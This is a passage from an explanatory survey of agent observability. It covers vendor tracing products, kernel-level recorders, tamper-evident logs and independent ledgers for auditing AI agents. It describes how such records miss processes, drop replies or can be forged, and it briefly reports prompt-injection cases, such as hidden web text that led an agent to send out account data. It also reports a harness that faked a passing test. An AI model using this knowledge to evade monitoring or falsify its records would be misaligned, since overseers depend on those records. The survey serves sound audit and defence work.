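- Many website plugins send requests to Claude without using the SDK. The API recorder covers them and the SDK recorder can't.
- Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry get only SDK traces.

A team can use both recorders together, and the spans for a request join in a single trace. For a shop that runs its own harness, the API recorder alone would record the four model calls but not the order lookup, much like a gateway. If the harness runs the lookup with the shop's own code instead of the tool runner, neither recorder appears to cover it, and the shop would have to create that span itself.

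The API recorder defaults to "Metadata only", which leaves out prompts and responses. Digital Matters recommends that agencies keep this setting until a client agrees in writing to send its content to a monitoring vendor. Developers using Managed Agents may not need the exported content, because the Console has its own timeline of each session. According to Anthropic's documentation, the timeline shows the content, timestamps and token use of every event and the result of each tool call.

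In their accounts of the launch, Anthropic writes that the SDKs export traces automatically, while Digital Matters describes an option that the developer turns on, so developers should check that spans arrive before relying on them. Anthropic may still change the spans' names and attributes during the beta, and it advises developers to pin their SDK version. One week after the launch, it released new major versions of the SDKs with breaking changes, though the release notes list none that affect the spans.

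### OpenAI's hosted agents

OpenAI has a hosted service, the Agents API, and a separate library, the Agents SDK, for agents that run on a developer's own machines. OpenAI's *Tracing* covers the hosted service. As of 27 October 2026, tracing was on by default for new sessions, and the dashboard showed each step's recorded inputs and outputs.

This setting and Anthropic's govern different things, although they look like opposite policies. OpenAI's dashboard displays text that OpenAI has already processed to run the agent, while Anthropic's default determines what gets sent to another company's servers. The Claude Console is a closer counterpart to OpenAI's dashboard, and it also shows content.

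OpenAI describes a recorded session in which a root agent started two subagents. The trace has 3 agent spans, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, and the turn took 1 minute 37 seconds.

| Tokens | Root agent | Subagent A | Subagent B | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 126,390 | 34,075 | 89,304 | 249,769 |
| Output | 1,567 | 465 | 667 | 2,699 |
| Total | 127,957 | 34,540 | 89,971 | 252,468 |

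The subagents used almost half of the tokens, and there were more than 90 input tokens for every output token, a much higher ratio than in the invented refund. OpenAI's agent spans count only the agent's own tokens, not its subagents', so adding the three totals doesn't double-count any.

OpenAI also distinguishes an unknown usage count from zero. Usage data can arrive after a turn ends, and the field is blank or null until then. The counts are not a final bill, and the guide gives no dollar figures.

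Once an organisation has enabled export, its developers can download traces from OpenAI in OpenTelemetry's format, one page at a time. Each download includes only the traces that are ready when the request arrives, and it doesn't set up delivery of later ones. OpenAI builds each trace after the turn ends, so traces are better suited to investigating a run afterwards than to triggering an alarm during it. OpenAI offers a separate stream of live events for following the agent's progress while it works.

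### LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust and Arize

LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust and Arize AX store traces from many sources and help developers judge the quality of the answers in them. Anthropic lists all four among twelve destinations for the Claude Platform's traces. Phoenix, Arize's open-source platform, is not on the list, but Anthropic says any tool with a standard OTLP endpoint can receive the traces.

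What these platforms can show depends partly on how they receive data. One way is through OpenTelemetry. Langfuse's *LLM Observability via OpenTelemetry* describes an endpoint that receives standard traces and translates their attributes into Langfuse's own format, since the GenAI conventions are still changing. LangSmith has such an endpoint too, and the software company Docker lists both addresses for exporting runs of its own agent tool. Fiddler's *Claude Code Integration* describes a similar setup, in which the monitoring company reads Claude Code's spans directly, with no extra software on the developer's machine.

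Langfuse traces Claude Code with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a set point, in this case after each response. The hook reads the transcript that Claude Code has saved on disk and sends it to Langfuse as a trace that includes tool inputs and outputs. A company could therefore leave every content setting in Anthropic's exporter off and still send its source code to Langfuse, because the hook gets the text from the saved transcript. Langfuse's integration for the Claude Agent SDK also includes inputs and outputs.

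The hook also reads transcripts whose format Anthropic describes as internal. Anthropic warns that any release can break a program that joins telemetry to the transcripts, and the same risk applies to the hook. A hook that runs after each response may also send nothing about the last response if the process dies partway through it, and that is often the run an engineer most wants to see.

A third way to collect traces is to use a wrapper around the provider's library, but wrappers fall behind when the provider adds new functions. Claude Managed Agents entered public beta in April 2026, and Braintrust's wrapper for Anthropic's Python library recorded ordinary model requests but not calls to create agents and run sessions. LangSmith's wrapper covers Managed Agents, but LangChain, LangSmith's maker, says it works only in TypeScript and traces only the top-level events of a session. Full tracing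 of subagents requires a separate event stream that the wrapper does not yet read.

The October export lets both platforms avoid this problem, because the spans now come from Anthropic instead of a wrapper. The LangSmith gap may remain, because Anthropic promises a record of every agent turn, model call and tool use but does not mention subagents in its announcement. A team that relies on subagents should run one and check whether its spans appear.

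A long list of destinations shows that many companies want to receive traces, but not how many teams send them. Anthropic's announcement quotes a founder of Foxglove, whose agents help robotics teams debug robots, on using the export with the analytics product PostHog. Such quotes confirm that some companies trace their agents, but sellers choose which customers to quote, and none of the product documentation gives the share of teams that trace theirs.

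### Sentry and Datadog

General monitoring products already record the rest of an application, such as web requests and database queries, and they add an agent's spans to the same record. Sentry's *Agent Tracing*, as of 21 July 2026, describes traces that put model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents in the same tree as the database queries behind them. If the refund's order lookup took six seconds, such a trace could show that one slow query caused the delay, while a trace of the agent alone would show only a slow tool.

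Sentry instruments more than ten agent frameworks automatically, including OpenAI's Agents SDK. Its dashboards show model costs and count input, output, cached and reasoning tokens separately. They also show each tool's error rate and 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95 per cent of its calls finish. Developers can add their own labels to split the cost by customer or feature. All of this is available on every plan, including the free one.

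Per-tool figures are useful because an average over the whole application can hide one bad component. Sentry gives the example of a tool that fails 5 per cent of the time, which it says ruins 1 in 20 agent runs. That is right only if each run calls the tool once and can't recover from a failure. With three independent calls per run, about 14 per cent of runs would have at least one failure. If the agent notices the error and tries again, far fewer runs would end badly. A team has to look at whole runs to know which case applies.

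Sentry also says that when a test detects a drop in quality, "the trace tells you why", which claims too much. In the refund case, the trace would lead an engineer to the policy search, and with content capture on, the engineer could read the outdated rule. The engineer would still have to infer whether M4 refused because of that rule.

Datadog's *Set Up Agent Console* explains how to connect Claude Code to a console that is in preview. The guide's settings export events and metrics but not traces, so a team that follows it gets counts, costs and a list of tool results, but not the span tree. Datadog provides the span tree in a separate product, LLM Observability, which can receive traces from the Claude Platform.

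### Cloudflare and Salesforce

A company that hosts other people's agents can record them without asking developers to install much. As of 4 August 2026, Cloudflare traced the turns, model calls, tool calls, approval requests and subagents of agents that ran on its servers. Its dashboard showed a run either as a timeline of spans or as a replay of the conversation.

Whether Cloudflare stores the text depends on which framework the developer chose. The Think framework and Cloudflare's wrapper for the AI SDK library leave out messages and tool content by default. The Flue framework stores messages, instructions, tool arguments and results unless the developer turns this off. Two teams at the same company could therefore use the same dashboard, leave the privacy settings at their defaults, and store very different amounts of customer data.

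Cloudflare warns that its traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". It may cut long messages and results to fit size limits, and the replay does not show images.

The August documentation described tracing as a free beta, with charges starting on 1 October at the company's existing monitoring prices. Each span counts as one event, so the refund run counts as eight. The free plan includes 200,000 events a day, enough for at most 25,000 runs of that size. On the paid plan, events beyond the monthly allowance cost $0.60 per million, so tracing the refund would cost about $0.000005. Its model calls cost $0.042, nearly 9,000 times as much. At these prices, customers have little financial reason to keep only a sample of their traces.

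Storage time is a tighter limit. Cloudflare keeps the data for three days on the free plan and seven on the paid one. If the customer complains about the refund two weeks later, the trace will be gone unless the shop exported it to another system.

Salesforce's Agentforce is a service for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that returns a session's turns, messages, model calls, actions, quality scores and user feedback. As of 26 October 2026, the interface could return only one session per request, and only if that session had started in the previous 72 hours.

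A company that wants a permanent copy in another tool therefore has to fetch every session within three days of its start. Salesforce's sample configuration relies on a custom component to collect the data, so someone has to build or adapt a program that lists recent sessions and requests them one by one. Salesforce plans a version that sends the data automatically.

### The products side by side

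In the following table, "not documented" means that the source for that row does not make clear whether the product has the feature.

| Product and date | Steps traced | Tokens and cost | Latency | Prompts and tool content stored by default | OpenTelemetry | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code (10 Oct 2026) and Agent SDK (20 Nov 2026) | Model requests, tools, permission waits, subagents' steps | Tokens by type; estimated dollars by model, subagent type, skill and tool server | Each step, with permission waits separate | No | Export | Traces in beta, off by default |
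| Claude Platform export (14 and 22 Oct 2026) | Agent turns, model calls, tool use | Tokens; dollars not documented | Each step | No | Export | Public beta |
| OpenAI's Agents API (27 Oct 2026) | Model responses, tools, subagents | Tokens per agent; dollars not documented | Each step | Yes | Export by download | On by default; release stage not documented |
| LangSmith, Langfuse, Braintrust, Arize AX and Datadog, for Claude Platform traces (14 Oct 2026) | Those that Anthropic exports | Tokens; dollars not documented | Each step | Only what the sender includes | Import | Export in public beta; platforms' own status not documented |
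| Sentry (21 Jul 2026) | Model calls, tools, handoffs, and the application's other operations | Tokens by type; model costs | Each step, and 95th percentile per tool | Not documented | Import | Available on all plans |
| Cloudflare Agents (4 Aug 2026) | Turns, model calls, tools, approvals, subagents | Tokens; dollars not documented | Each step | Depends on the framework | Export | Beta; charges from 1 Oct 2026 |
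| Salesforce Agentforce (26 Oct 2026) | Turns, messages, model calls, actions, scores, feedback | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, once collection is on | Export, one session at a time | Beta |

Observability tools record the order and duration of an agent's steps most reliably, because software that wraps a step can measure when it began and ended without anyone having to interpret the result. This holds only for steps that the software covers. If a tool call is missing from the trace, the agent may never have made it, or the software may not trace that kind of tool.

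Token counts rank a close second for requests that finished normally, if the reader knows whether they include cached tokens and subagents. Only Claude Code and Sentry document figures in dollars, and Claude Code's are estimates. The provider's billing data is a better starting point for charging customers.

Products differ most in how much of each step's content they record. With default settings, OpenAI's dashboard and a Flue agent's trace on Cloudflare would show the manager what the policy search returned, but the spans from Claude Code and the Claude Platform export would not. If a complaint arrives late, it also matters who holds the trace and for how long.

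These entries come almost entirely from the companies that sell the products, and they describe intended behaviour, not test results. A team can test a product by tracing a run whose events it already knows, such as one with a failed tool call, a subagent, a cached prompt and a search result containing an unusual word. The team can then check whether each appears in the trace and compare the token total with the provider's figure.

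## Recording actions from outside the agent and protecting the record

A tool span records the command an agent requested, how long it took and perhaps what it returned, but not what the command did on the machine. Suppose the policy search in the refund example had been a shell command, `python find_policy.py refund`. The script opens a copy of the policies on the local disk and starts a second Python process to fetch a newer copy, but that process cannot reach the policy server. The script then prints the 14-day rule from the local copy and exits normally. The trace would show one successful search, but not the old file or the failed connection, which together explain why the subagent received a superseded policy.

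The shop's developers could add spans inside this script, but an agent can also write a script during the run or start a program that nobody has instrumented.

A harness can even fail to record events that it handled itself. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such gaps in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, it rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the record for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records still looked complete. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers counted 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

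### Processes, files and connections

A program reaches files, the network and other programs through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request is a system call. The harness makes system calls to create a process and load Python into it, and the script makes more to open the policy file and contact the server. A recorder that collects system calls captures all of these, whether or not the script's author planned for them to be recorded.

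Many programs run on a machine at once, so the recorder has to pick out the agent's calls. It starts from the agent's own process and adds every process that a member of the group creates. For the policy search, the result might look like this:

```
support agent
└─ python find_policy.py refund
   ├─ open      policies-2025.json       succeeded
   └─ python update_policies.py
      └─ connect   policy server         failed
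```

A recorder can collect the calls in several ways. On Linux, a monitoring program can use the ptrace interface to intercept another program's system calls and inspect their arguments. The extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF) instead runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, after the kernel has checked them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains that eBPF can add much less overhead, because the system does not have to switch constantly between the kernel and a separate monitor. A recorder can also check the list of running processes several times a second. This works on most operating systems but misses any process that starts and ends between two checks.

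The process tree still has no link to the trace, so a person or program has to work out which model response led to which process.

### AgentSight's matching by lineage, time and text

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record both the model's traffic and the machine's activity. Traffic to a model provider is encrypted, so it attaches probes to the functions in libraries such as OpenSSL that handle the text before encryption and after decryption. Other probes record process starts, file opens and network connections. The developer does not have to change the agent's code.

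AgentSight then matches the two streams using three signals:

- whether the process descends from the agent
- whether the action came within a short window, 100 to 500 milliseconds, after a model response
- whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call

In the refund, M2's response contains the search command, and a process with the same arguments starts moments later, so all three signals link the process to M2. M2's response doesn't contain the old policy file's name, so AgentSight can link that file to M2 only through timing and the process tree.

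After the matching, a second language model reads the combined trace and writes an assessment with a confidence score. This assessment is an inferred record, although the events it is based on were recorded by instrumentation.

To measure the overhead, the researchers ran Claude Code three times with AgentSight and three times without it on each of three tasks. The slowdown was 3.4 per cent for studying a code repository, 4.9 per cent (1.1 seconds) for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling. Because an agent's running time usually varies between runs, three runs are too few to show how much of the slowdown came from AgentSight.

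The rest of the evaluation consists of three case studies. In the first, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly classified the sequence as an attack. In the second, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating a failing search. In the third, it traced six subagents working on the same code and showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked, which an ordinary span tree would have shown only as slow tools.

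Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of AgentSight's links were right, how many attacks it missed or how often it raised false alarms. Their evidence does not support their claim that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships". For example, if two subagents receive responses within the same half-second and both start Python, timing cannot show which response led to which process, and the command text may not either.

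### ExecWeave's rule for leaving a link out

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, treat a wrong link between a tool call and a process as potentially worse than a missing one, because a wrong link can attribute one agent's action to another. ExecWeave takes the command from a tool call and looks for processes that started soon afterwards. By default it searches for at most three seconds, stopping earlier if the tool call finishes or another command begins. A process fits if its program name or arguments match the command. ExecWeave draws a link only if exactly one process fits, and labels it as inferred and non-causal.

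Under this rule, the refund's policy search might get no link, because the search script and its update process both run in Python and so both can fit.

The rule fails when the recorder misses the right process and only one similar process remains, because ExecWeave then links to that process. Wong and Chen demonstrated this with constructed event streams. When several candidates were visible, ExecWeave left the link out as intended, while a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. A simpler rule that compared only program paths did as well as the full method. These tests checked the rule's behaviour, and Wong and Chen do not offer them as a measure of accuracy on real runs.

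ExecWeave's portable recorder checks the process list at intervals, so it often misses short-lived processes. The researchers tested it with child processes of known length, running 30 trials for each setting. When the recorder checked every 20 milliseconds, it caught a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. When it checked every 500 milliseconds, it never caught that process, and it missed more than half of those lasting about a quarter of a second. If a process is missing from such a record, that is therefore only weak evidence that it never ran.

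Recording also slowed the workloads. On three workloads made of file operations and short child processes, the median run took 408.8, 85.2 and 62.3 per cent longer. The largest percentage comes from a job that took less than a tenth of a second without recording, and the added time was under 0.4 seconds, but the longest job went from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds. AgentSight's figures are much lower, but they come from agent tasks that include waiting for a model, so we can't use the two sets of figures to judge which recorder is more efficient.

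Wong and Chen also traced one real run, in which agents built with the AutoGen framework used a small model running on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and the connection to the model server. It linked three agents to the same process, because AutoGen ran them together. If that process had deleted a file, the operating system's record alone could not have shown which agent was responsible.

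### Files that outlast a process, and sessions that share a machine

A process tree does not link an agent to effects that pass through a file. For example, an agent might write a script at noon that the machine's scheduler runs at midnight, in a process that does not descend from the agent. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the kernel mark every file that an agent's process writes and every process that later reads a marked file. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the application's trace. It added 0.2 to 3.5 per cent to running time on the workloads tested.

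A mark means only that influence was possible, since the midnight process might read the file and ignore it. Agent-Warden also links a parent process to the final state of each child that exits, which the researchers describe as a deliberate overestimate.

If several agents run on one machine, the recorder must also tie each system call to the right session. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment with a separate process tree, and put a recorder in each one. In 10 trials with three sessions at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events went to the wrong session's log. The method does not cover agents that share a host without this isolation, that started before the recorder, or that run inside a code editor.

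The same researchers collected system calls and application records for 4,047 sessions, some of them attacks. Programs trained to detect the attacks generally did better with both records than with either one. A tool that secretly reads a password file leaves a trace in the system calls, while a misleading instruction in a tool's description appears in the application record. System calls can also look ordinary during an attack. The median harmless and malicious sessions matched on the main system-call measures, and the differences were in the extreme cases.

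### The missing reason

System calls do not contain the reason for an action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The low-level event is the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document induced it. AgentSight also records the model's text, but any reason in that text is the model's own account.

The recorder's position also limits what it can show. Wong and Chen point out that a recorder on the shop's machine can log a connection to a hosted model or a remote tool server but not what happens there. If an agent opens a file and then makes a network connection, the record of those two events doesn't prove that the file's contents left the machine.

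Li and colleagues propose a graph, Agent-BOM, that joins these scattered records for a security audit. One layer holds lasting components such as models, tools and stored memory, and the other holds the goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions from the run. An auditor finds the point where a risk entered, traces it backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, and then checks, for example, whether the user had authorised the action. The graph could connect a malicious note saved to memory on Monday with a harmful command on Friday, a link that two separate traces would not show.

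The Agent-BOM paper tests its graph in an agent environment called OpenClaw, on four attack scenarios covering ten types of risk. It also compares Agent-BOM with nine existing kinds of record, including logs and traces, and finds that only Agent-BOM fully answers all six audit questions, but the questions and ratings are the paper's own. The graph's "reasoning" entries may come from the model's text or a later judgement, and putting either in a graph does not make it more reliable. ExecWeave shows how well supported each link is by grading it from A, for certain directly recorded system calls, to D, for inferences.

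### A hash chain for the refund

The discussion so far concerns whether the record includes every relevant event (completeness). A separate question is whether anyone has changed the record since the software wrote it (integrity). Wang and colleagues distinguish logged, tamper-evident and attested traces. A logged trace is only stored, so anyone with write access may be able to change it unnoticed. Changing a tamper-evident trace leaves a mismatch that a checker can find. An attested trace comes with cryptographic proof about the system that produced it.

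Tamper-evident logs usually rely on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a digest. Changing the text changes the digest. A hash chain computes each entry's digest from the entry's text and the previous digest. The digests below are invented and shortened.

```
1  Policy search returned the 14-day rule    H(0000 + text 1) = 7a1c
2  Subagent reported "too old"               H(7a1c + text 2) = e04b
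3  M4 refused the refund                     H(e04b + text 3) = 59d2
```

Suppose someone later changes "14-day" to "30-day" in the first entry, so that the subagent appears to have misread a correct policy. A checker recomputes the first digest and gets c3f8 instead of 7a1c. If the forger also replaces the stored digest, the second entry's digest no longer matches, because it was computed from 7a1c. To hide the change, the forger would have to recompute the whole chain, which would end in a different value, say 0b96.

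An auditor can detect this only with a trustworthy copy of the original last digest, 59d2. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which uses such a chain for robots, therefore signs the last digest at intervals or stores it with a separate service. The longer the interval, the more entries someone could remove from the end without immediate detection. Without this safeguard, such deletions are easy. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested its own signed log and found that it exposed changed entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

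None of this ensures that an entry was true when it was written. If the harness had originally written "30-day", the chain would still verify. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent. They made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in 14 more. All 28 false records passed verification.

Attestation leaves the same gap. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how protected hardware can prove to a remote checker that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. This rules out a secretly altered harness, but SWE-agent dropped replies while running exactly as released, so an attested copy would have dropped them too.

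### Which systems protect their traces

The observability systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed do not report tamper-evidence, signing or attestation, though they may still have these protections. Dai and colleagues used one language model to assess the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and a second to check the assessments. They found that no framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, and one of those logs had a checksum that the framework itself computed.

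Several research prototypes from 2026 protect their records. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the runtime sign a receipt for every tool call, so if a model reports five search results and the receipt lists three, the mismatch is visible. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) creates signed receipts for calls between agents. Its developers ran the checker on 240 executions, all on one laptop. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trail on a blockchain. *HANSARD* (2026), a reference architecture, goes further towards attestation by placing recorders outside the agents, keeping their signing keys in protected hardware and numbering the entries on each channel. A gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry, but the numbering can't reveal actions on a channel that has no recorder.

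The prototypes' own measurements suggest that overhead is a minor obstacle. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the security checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds. *Proof of Execution* (2026) took about 2.7 milliseconds per execution to sign and link its traces, which was 65.9 per cent of the time for a minimal job but 4.4 per cent for a larger batch. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) needed 16.9 per cent more storage, and checking a record took 0.47 milliseconds, compared with 16.88 seconds to rerun the task.

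### A second record

An auditor needs another record to check whether a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log lists three external emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The extra email may have come from the agent or from a person using the account, but an auditor with only the signed log would not know it existed. The paper also shows that disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If a company says that a person approves every email, one email without an approval disproves the claim, provided the approval records are complete. Supporting the claim requires a record that no email can bypass.

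Dai and colleagues built such a second record for coding agents. They routed all model traffic through a logging server and separately recorded processes and file changes, in a ledger that the harness could not write to. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Entries found only in the ledger suggested that the harness's record was missing something, and entries found only in the harness's record suggested that they had been invented or changed.

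On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and never falsely reported invented text in the unaltered records. It also correctly reported omissions in 15 unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped replies. In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exceptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Without the ledger, the best model reader noticed about half of the altered records, and panels of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37 per cent.

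In the hardest test, a modified harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model, so the logged model traffic also showed a pass. The process record exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed, because it included the failed test's exit code. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger misses its content and holds only its exit code. The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. Because an operator could rewrite the ledger, the researchers compared it with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

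### The EU's logging requirement

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The text Zhao and colleagues quote does not mention the reasons for those events, and they say it does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or product, and a shop's refund agent probably would not. In September 2026 the international and European standards on AI logging were still awaiting final approval.

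## Recording the reasons an agent gives

Spans, system calls and signed logs hold no reason for M4's refusal unless somebody adds one. A reason can come from four sources:

- the raw chain of thought that M4 generated before its reply
- a summary or encrypted copy of that text, which the model provider returns in its place
- a rationale that the harness requires M4 to write into a field when it acts
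- a reconstruction, in which a later model call works out how M4's input could have led to its output

The chain of thought and the rationale are declared records under Wang and colleagues' labels, and a reconstruction is an inferred record. A provider's summary is harder to label because one model generated the reasoning and another reworded it.

### What model providers return

Developers who run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can keep everything the model generates. For example, Qwen3-8B has a "thinking" mode that writes out its reasoning, and Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) collected that text for a comparison in *Watson*. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also gives full access to its reasoning, according to the developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

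Hosted models return less of their reasoning. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's reasoning output, no setting returned the raw chain of thought as of 25 November 2026. Claude's responses instead contain thinking blocks, each with a text field and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program sends the block back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt the signature so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. The shop would therefore have a complete copy of M4's chain of thought that it couldn't read.

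A setting called `display` controls what the text field contains. With `summarized`, the field contains a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. With `omitted`, the default on Anthropic's current models, the field is empty.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Later models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, leave the thinking field empty by default.

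Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries instead of the raw reasoning. It recommends the empty field because the reply starts to stream sooner. Neither setting saves money, because Anthropic bills the full reasoning as output tokens either way.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy for hosted models as of June 2026. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and its guide gives no reason for this. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, though OpenAI sometimes has to verify their organisation first. They can also request an encrypted copy of the reasoning for continuing a conversation, an option that OpenAI still listed in September. In OpenAI's example, the summary of a model's reasoning about the capital of France is in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"). A reader who found that sentence in a trace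 could easily mistake it for the chain of thought.

Summaries can also be missing. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describing OpenAI's internal plans confirmed that o3, an older model, sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools. Agents depend on tools, so this affected the runs that people most wanted to trace. The reply also mentioned an improved process for GPT-5 models.

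Some newer Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls about what they have found and what they will do next. Anthropic says these notes are meant for the person watching the agent and are not reasoning. In its example, the model writes before editing a file that some code never refreshes an expired token and that the edit will add the missing call. An auditor could use such notes, but the model can skip any of them and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls. The developer receives only a summary of each note. OpenAI similarly labels messages that precede a tool call `commentary`.

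### What reaches the trace

The attributes that OpenTelemetry defines for a model call include none for the reason behind a decision. Reasoning text has a place inside the recorded messages instead. A message can have several parts, and OpenTelemetry's Python code includes a part of type `reasoning`. If the shop had requested summaries and turned on content capture, the parts of M4's output might look like this:

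```
[
  {"type": "reasoning",
   "content": "The policy check reports a 14-day limit.
               The order is 20 days old."},
  {"type": "text",
   "content": "Your order is outside our 14-day refund period."}
]
```

The reasoning part has only these two fields, so a provider's summary and an open-weight model's raw chain of thought look the same in a trace. A team that uses both kinds of model should add a custom attribute that records which of the two the text is.

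The content-capture settings in the Python code can send content to spans, events or both, but users can't choose which types of content to capture. Anyone who turns capture on to get the reasoning also gets the customer's message and the order record, unless a filter removes them.

Claude Code leaves the model's thinking out of its telemetry even when a team turns on nearly everything else. The event for a model response includes only the text blocks. Anthropic redacts thinking from logged request and response bodies, including thinking from earlier turns that a request repeats. Its documentation specifies this for bodies recorded in the event, but describes bodies saved as files as untruncated and doesn't mention redaction. A team that wants the thinking, or wants to be sure it isn't stored, would need to open a file to check.

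The files that Claude Code saves for its own use may not contain the reasoning either. In *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, McCanna looked for it in a session log on disk and found a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna thought this worth knowing "before you promise anyone an audit trail". Langfuse's hook reads these files, so it could not have recovered the reasoning from that session.

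Reasoning that reaches a platform may still be hard to find there. In *Guidance Needed on Reasoning Models Integration for Phoenix*, a post on Arize's community forum, a developer reported that Phoenix showed a model's reasoning only among the raw attributes, not in the formatted message view. The developer had put the text in a custom field that the OpenInference names did not cover. The post is undated, and Phoenix may have changed since. A team can check any platform by sending a message with a reasoning part and seeing where it appears.

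### AgentTrace's record type for reasoning

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a logging format that records reasoning separately instead of as part of a message. Every record belongs to one of three "surfaces". Operational records cover the agent's method calls, with their arguments, results and durations. Contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems such as databases and web services. Cognitive records hold excerpts labelled as thought, plan or reflection, with the model's name and token counts.

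All three share an envelope containing an identifier, a timestamp, the agent's name, and the trace and span identifiers. A reader can use these to go from the order lookup's contextual record to the cognitive record of the model call that followed it. The format also lets an organisation handle reasoning separately from other data. For instance, the shop could delete cognitive records after a week and keep operational ones for a year.

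AgentTrace is a Python package that wraps the public methods of an agent's code. The wrapper writes an operational record when a method starts and another when the method ends or fails. Before writing the second record, it searches the result for a marked reasoning segment. It recognises tags, other text markers, and JSON fields with names such as `plan` or `reflection`. It logs any segment it finds as a cognitive record and passes on the rest of the reply.

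If there is no such segment, AgentTrace writes no cognitive record. For M4 on a hosted Claude model with default settings, the thinking text would be empty, so there would be nothing to extract. AgentTrace can therefore organise only the reasoning that the provider returns to the developer.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe the instrumentation as non-intrusive, but removing a segment from the reply changes what the rest of the harness receives. If the harness would normally put that segment into the next prompt, the model has to continue without it. A developer could avoid this by logging a copy and leaving the reply unchanged.

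*AgentTrace* presents a design and reports no experiment. AlSayyad and colleagues argue that the overhead is low because a successful call usually produces two events and the export runs in the background, but they give no timings. They also say that a record must be faithful to the agent's internal behaviour, but a logging format cannot guarantee that because it stores whatever text the model produced.

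### A decision record for M4

A shop that doesn't want to depend on the provider's display policy can ask for the reason as part of the action. For a step that calls a tool, the developer adds a required argument, such as `reason`, to the tool's definition. M4 writes to the customer and calls no tool, so the shop would request structured output, a reply with named fields. One field would hold the message to the customer, and the others would hold the record, which the harness would remove before sending the message.

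A separate tool for recording reasons is harder to make mandatory. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reject any request that forces the model to call a tool. Anthropic recommends structured outputs or strict tool use instead.

Several current Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply, so it is safer to word the field as a request for a short justification of the decision than as a request for the model's thoughts. A team can monitor these refusals in Claude Code, whose refusal event can include the category `reasoning_extraction`.

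An invented record for M4 might look like this:

```
FILLED IN BY THE HARNESS
  Step                 M4, refund run, 6.0–7.5 s
  Model                example-model-2026-08
  Items supplied       E1  customer's message
                       E2  order record
                       E3  subagent's message (written by M3)
  Action               reply to customer; no payment call

FILLED IN BY THE AGENT
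  Goal                 Decide whether shop policy allows this refund
  Evidence cited       E2: order arrived 20 days ago
                       E3: order is past the 14-day limit
  Options considered   Grant the refund; refuse it
  Choice               Refuse
  Why not grant it     The order arrived more than 14 days ago
```

Software can fill in the upper half because the harness assembled M4's input, made the call and handled the result. Only the agent can supply the lower half, although software can check some of it:

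- **Goal.** The harness has the customer's message and the agent's instructions. How the model interpreted them is available only in the model's own words.
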